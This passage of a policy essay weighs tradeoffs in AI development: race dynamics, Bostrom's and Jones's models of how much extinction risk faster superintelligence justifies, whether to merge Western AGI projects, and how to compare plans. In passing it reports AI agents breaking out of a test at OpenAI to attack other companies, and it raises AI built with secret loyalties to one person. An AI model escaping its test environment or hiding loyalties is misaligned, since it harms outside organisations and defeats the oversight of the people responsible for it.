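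The payoffs are guesses as well. If racing against a pauser were worth 9 instead of 7, each side would have to be 80% sure that the other would pause before pausing itself, instead of 57%. No evidence can settle whether 7 or 9 is right. People who build AI and people who fear it will probably choose different numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job. The models are more useful for showing which change would help than for predicting what anyone will do.

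Beliefs about risk can also change within months. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ruled out doing much to slow development because others would go ahead regardless, according to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, after a summer in which AI had advanced much faster and AI agents had broken out of a test at OpenAI to attack other companies. Fear could fade just as quickly after a quiet year, so an agreement that companies reach after an accident needs penalties that will still apply when they are less worried.

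Finally, talk of a race can help to cause one. In a stag hunt, a government that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of pausing should pause, and one that puts the chance at 50% should race. A few belligerent speeches could lower that estimate from 60% to 50%, even if the speakers only wanted more money for data centres. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, Chinese officials have to consider that he may mean it, and American officials will see any preparations China makes as proof that it was racing all along.

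## Tradeoffs and the least bad plan

Even without a race, leaders would have to decide how fast to build advanced AI, who should build it and how much danger to accept. The essayist's sixth belief is that these decisions will involve hard tradeoffs. The argument has three steps:

1. Any plan with a significant risk of human extinction is a bad plan.
2. Every feasible plan has such a risk.
3. The task is therefore to pick the least bad of the feasible plans.

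Whether a plan is bad depends on the alternatives, so the first step is less obvious than it sounds. An operation that kills one patient in ten is a terrible idea for a healthy person but may be a good one for somebody who would otherwise die within the year. If the present course carries a 20% risk of extinction, a plan that cuts the risk to 5% is very good, although 5% is still significant. The conclusion doesn't need the first step, because people should choose the best available plan whether or not they call it bad.

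Two groups reject the second step, for opposite reasons. Supporters of a halt, such as MIRI's leaders, think states could agree to one and that little risk from AI would remain while it held. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies, don't think the danger of extinction justifies drastic measures. Both groups could accept the third step, but they would choose from different sets of options.

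The essayist also treats feasibility as fixed, when effort can change it. Suppose the present course has a 20% risk of extinction and a treaty would reduce it to 5%. Campaigning for the treaty takes people away from other safety work, so the risk rises to 21% if the campaign fails. The campaign then lowers the overall risk if it has more than a one-in-sixteen chance of securing the treaty, since 1/16 × 5% + 15/16 × 21% = 20%. If enough people refuse to help because they think a treaty is infeasible, that chance may fall below one in sixteen partly because of their refusal.

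Judgements about whether a plan such as a treaty is feasible can go out of date quickly. Amodei, for example, went from ruling out a slowdown to asking for one within the same year. Anyone who calls a plan infeasible should say how unlikely it is, by what date, and what would change that estimate.

### What a year's delay costs

Slowing AI development gives researchers time to make AI safer, but in the meantime some people will die whom AI-designed medicine might have saved, and the world stays exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. A year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by enough to outweigh the other risks and the lost benefits.

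Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the main drawback of waiting is that another catastrophe might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.2% a year, it offsets only 0.16 points of the reduction, because a launch today would have only an 80% chance of going well. Further delay remains worthwhile for about 22 years, until the risk from AI is below 2%.

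The answer is very different for someone who counts only the people alive today, a view philosophers call person-affecting. Bostrom (2026) works out the best date from this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

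In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Most of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

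Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk falls to 18.6%. The table gives the best waiting times for several starting risks.

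| Risk falls each year by | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate speed. If research is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch, and if research is very slow, waiting achieves little. Bostrom varied several assumptions, which changed the dates but not this pattern. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to 6.7 years. If people are also moderately averse to gambling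 with their lives, it rises to 8.4 years, and they launch with a risk of about 21%.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the real thing and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year over those five years. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best plan for people now alive, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then to reach AGI as quickly as possible and wait 1.3 years before deploying it.

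By his figures, the hurried launch has a risk of about 10.5%. If developers instead took the full five years and then paused for nine months, the risk would be 9.4%, so hurrying gains four and a half years and adds about one percentage point of risk. But without any pause, the risk would be 20% for the hurried launch and 15.5% for the slower one, so hurrying would add 4.5 points. A company that has raced to be first may be unwilling to pause just as its system becomes most valuable.

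Bostrom's death rate is also too high for judging short delays. He turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% yearly chance of death. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.75% of the world's population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With 0.75% in the formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year increases from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate rises as people age. At the 0.75% rate, hurrying to AGI would save about 3% of the people now alive, enough to justify one extra percentage point of risk, but not 4.5.

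Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he belongs to the generation whose lives Bostrom wants to extend, but he disagrees because he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of humanity that would die. On that reading, the simplest model would favour killing almost 97% of people so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when average life expectancy goes up, not what anyone should accept. He does not think the person-affecting view covers all of ethics, though he points out that governments usually care about even fewer people than it includes.

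He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He is most comfortable with a pause in which a leading developer uses up part of its own lead, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is close to this, except that it comes before training the next model, not after building one capable of AGI.

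### Growth against risk

A delay also postpones economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that a journal published in 2024, examines how much risk growth could justify. In the first of the working paper's two models, an AI makes everyone 10% richer for each year that society runs it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should run the AI. If the risk were 2%, the equivalent loss would be 12%, and society should never start.

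As people get richer, extra money adds less to their lives and survival is worth more to them, so eventually they should stop. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones finds it more realistic to assume that money can provide only so much wellbeing. Under one version of that assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

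In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction for different benefits. The middle and bottom rows assume a limit to how much money can improve people's lives.

| How quickly extra money loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
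| Faster | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| Faster still | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

In the lower rows, longer lives justify far more risk than infinite wealth does. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. At his discount rate, this makes a life worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25% risk of losing it.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In the middle row, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7% to 3%, because there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. This assumes that without AI the death rate would never improve. If ordinary medicine would halve it by 2080 anyway, most of the benefit to future generations disappears.

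Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added that option to the model and later found an error in the code. The corrected version showed some cases in which pausing was best. Like Bostrom's footnote, Jones's model does not distinguish between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse, because extinction also prevents all future lives, should accept less risk than the table suggests.

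### Would haste help Trump and Xi live longer?

Haste appeals most to old people, who are less likely to survive a delay. The essayist thinks Trump and Xi would probably have the best chance of survival if AGI and its medicine arrived quickly, even at a significant risk of human extinction, because they might not live through a significant pause. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that selfish people in general should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity.

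In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, an American man of 80, Trump's age, has a 5.6% chance of dying within a year and lives 8.5 more years on average. For an American man of 73, Xi's age, the figures are 2.9% and 12.7 years. Life expectancy at 65 and at 80 is one and a half to two years shorter in China than in the United States, according to the statistics site GeoRank, but heads of government get better care than most patients in either country.

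Suppose superintelligence would arrive in two years if we rush and in seven if we pause, and could treat ageing as soon as it arrived. By the American table, Trump has an 89% chance of living two more years and a 57% chance of living seven. For Xi, the figures are 94% and 76%. If we ignore the risk of extinction, the pause reduces Trump's chance of getting the treatment by more than a third, and Xi's by about a fifth.

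But haste also risks the years they would have had anyway. The next table shows how many years the treatment would have to add, on average, for haste to increase each man's life expectancy. A 10% chance of 50 extra years counts as five years.

| Risk of extinction with haste, and after a pause | Trump | Xi |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 2.5% | 0.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 20%, 10% | 5 years | 22 years |
| 50%, 25% | 158 years | no number is enough |

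The essayist's claim is therefore plausible for either man if he thinks the risk is small. If he puts the risk at 20%, Trump would need only a modest hope of longevity medicine, but Xi would need to expect something close to what Bostrom envisions. Both would also need to expect the treatment soon after superintelligence. If it took another ten years to develop, Trump would have only about a 26% chance of living to receive it, even if superintelligence were rushed.

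There is little evidence that either leader thinks this way. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing picked up Xi telling Vladimir Putin that, by some predictions, people might live to 150 this century. That shows some interest in long life, but he wasn't talking about AI. Rivalry with China would explain Trump's opposition to a slowdown just as well if he were younger. Old people may also be reluctant to gamble. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. Many old people also care about their grandchildren, who are young enough to wait safely.

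Negotiators can allow for the possibility without knowing what either man privately wants. They could exempt medical AI from a pause and offer to fund research on ageing. Bostrom notes that a treatment for ageing that didn't require AGI would make a longer wait worthwhile, so the exemption might also give everyone else less reason to hurry.

### One project or several

A government that wants to slow the race between its own companies could merge them into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, the concentration of power and security.

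A single project would have no Western rivals, though its internal teams might still compete. Removing those rivals helps less if the government could restrain several companies by regulation, or if competition leads companies to publish safety research and expose one another's mistakes. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and give the project time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own companies, stealing more technology or blockading Taiwan. If the project's purpose was to beat China, using its lead to pause might also be politically hard.

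A single AI project would almost certainly make power more concentrated. Outsiders would have less access to advanced AI, because the project would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems. Fewer independent experts could notice if someone had built an AI with secret loyalties to one person, which would make a coup easier. The law could limit what the project may do and let other companies sell services based on its models, but Forethought asks what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring those limits. Competing companies check one another because their survival depends on it, so those checks are harder to remove.

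A single project has fewer systems to secure and could use the government's best defences, but it is also a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development in one project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it has little confidence in this. That conclusion depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which its researchers put below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of AI takeover by a tenth but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by three percentage points, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Centralising is then worthwhile only if the risk of takeover is above 30%. Someone who puts that risk at 50% could agree with Forethought about the concentration of power and still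 want a single project.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since provided an example of the ability to refuse government demands, which a merger would remove. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms and go to court, while managers of a government project who refused might lose their jobs. But a company that can refuse a president's orders can also refuse a sensible safety order, so several projects need a regulator that can enforce its rules.

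Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could compete, but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The two designs are fairly similar, which suggests that people on both sides of the argument could work on them together.

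Openness and security conflict in a similar way. Publishing details of a model lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but may help a thief or a rival. Giving trusted auditors access reduces the conflict, but the public then has to trust the auditors. METR's redacted report also shows how much a company may still withhold.

### Compromise now or credibility later

Advocates face a tradeoff between winning something now and keeping the trust they will need later. Suppose a group can raise a weak audit law's chance of passing from 20% to 40% by calling the law sufficient. If the law would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the group's support lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average. After a serious accident, Congress might consider a strong law that would lower the risk by five points. The group could raise that law's chance of passing by ten percentage points if it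 had always said what it believed, but by only five if it had called the weak law sufficient. The lost influence would mean 0.25 points less risk reduction on average if Congress considered the strong law, so supporting the weak law is worthwhile only if the chance of that happening is below 80%.

Short timelines therefore favour compromise, because AI may arrive before there is a second opportunity. But much of the downside of compromise is avoidable. In this example the group loses credibility because it called the weak law sufficient. It could instead have supported the law while saying publicly that much more was necessary. That might have annoyed the politicians who sponsored the law, but it would have left the group free to ask for more.

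A weak reporting rule that Congress can strengthen later is a reasonable first step, but a weak national law that overrides stronger state laws may be worse than no law. A law that requires a lot of paperwork could also take staff away from safety work. Advocates can ask for an expiration date or a mandatory congressional review so that the compromise doesn't become permanent by default.

Refusing to compromise can also damage credibility. An ignored call for a pause can become the kind of false alarm Cotton-Barratt warned about. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, governments may be less willing to pause again when it would help. Advocates can protect their credibility by saying in advance what they expect to happen and how sure they are. Someone who gave a 20% chance of disaster is not discredited if no disaster happens, although opponents will probably claim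 otherwise.

### Comparing plans that are bad in different ways

A treaty might lower the risk of extinction but require a powerful enforcement agency, while a national project might save time but increase the risk of tyranny. People should compare such plans against the same baseline, which is what would probably happen without any of them, not a safe world in which nobody builds dangerous AI. The estimates for each plan should also include the chance that it fails or that officials carry it out badly, because people can easily end up comparing their own plan at its best with a rival plan at its worst.

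The next table gives invented estimates for the present course and three alternatives. The delay is the average number of years each would postpone the benefits of superintelligence.

| Plan | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | 20% | 8% | 0 |
| Pacing with audits | 16% | 8% | 1 year |
| National project | 17% | 15% | 0 |
| Treaty push | 13% | 12% | 4 years |

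No plan is best in every column, so the choice depends on how the columns are weighted. If one percentage point of extinction risk counts as 1, someone who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction would count each percentage point of tyranny risk as 0.5. A year's delay might count as 0.2 for someone worried only about other threats to humanity's survival, 0.75 for someone counting the people who now die each year, or 2.5 at the death rate in Bostrom's model. With the middle weight for delay, the treaty push scores 13 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 22, where lower is better.

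| Weight on tyranny, and on a year's delay | Present course | Pacing with audits | National project | Treaty push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.75 | 24 | **20.8** | 24.5 | 22 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 24 | 20.2 | 24.5 | **19.8** |
| 1, 0.75 | 28 | **24.8** | 32 | 28 |
| 0.1, 2.5 | 20.8 | 19.3 | **18.5** | 24.2 |

Each of the three alternatives wins under some reasonable weights, so anyone who calls one of them the least bad needs to say which weights they are using. But pacing beats the present course in every row, and would lose to it only if a year's delay were worse than four points of extinction risk. People with very different values who accept these estimates could therefore agree to leave the present course, and argue about the weights only when choosing what to do instead.

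The estimates need the same check. If the treaty push had a 15% risk of extinction instead of 13%, it would be worse than pacing in the second row as well. Nobody can estimate such risks to within two points, so that row does not justify choosing the treaty over pacing. It may justify funding inspection methods, which would make a treaty safer and show whether the lower figure is realistic.
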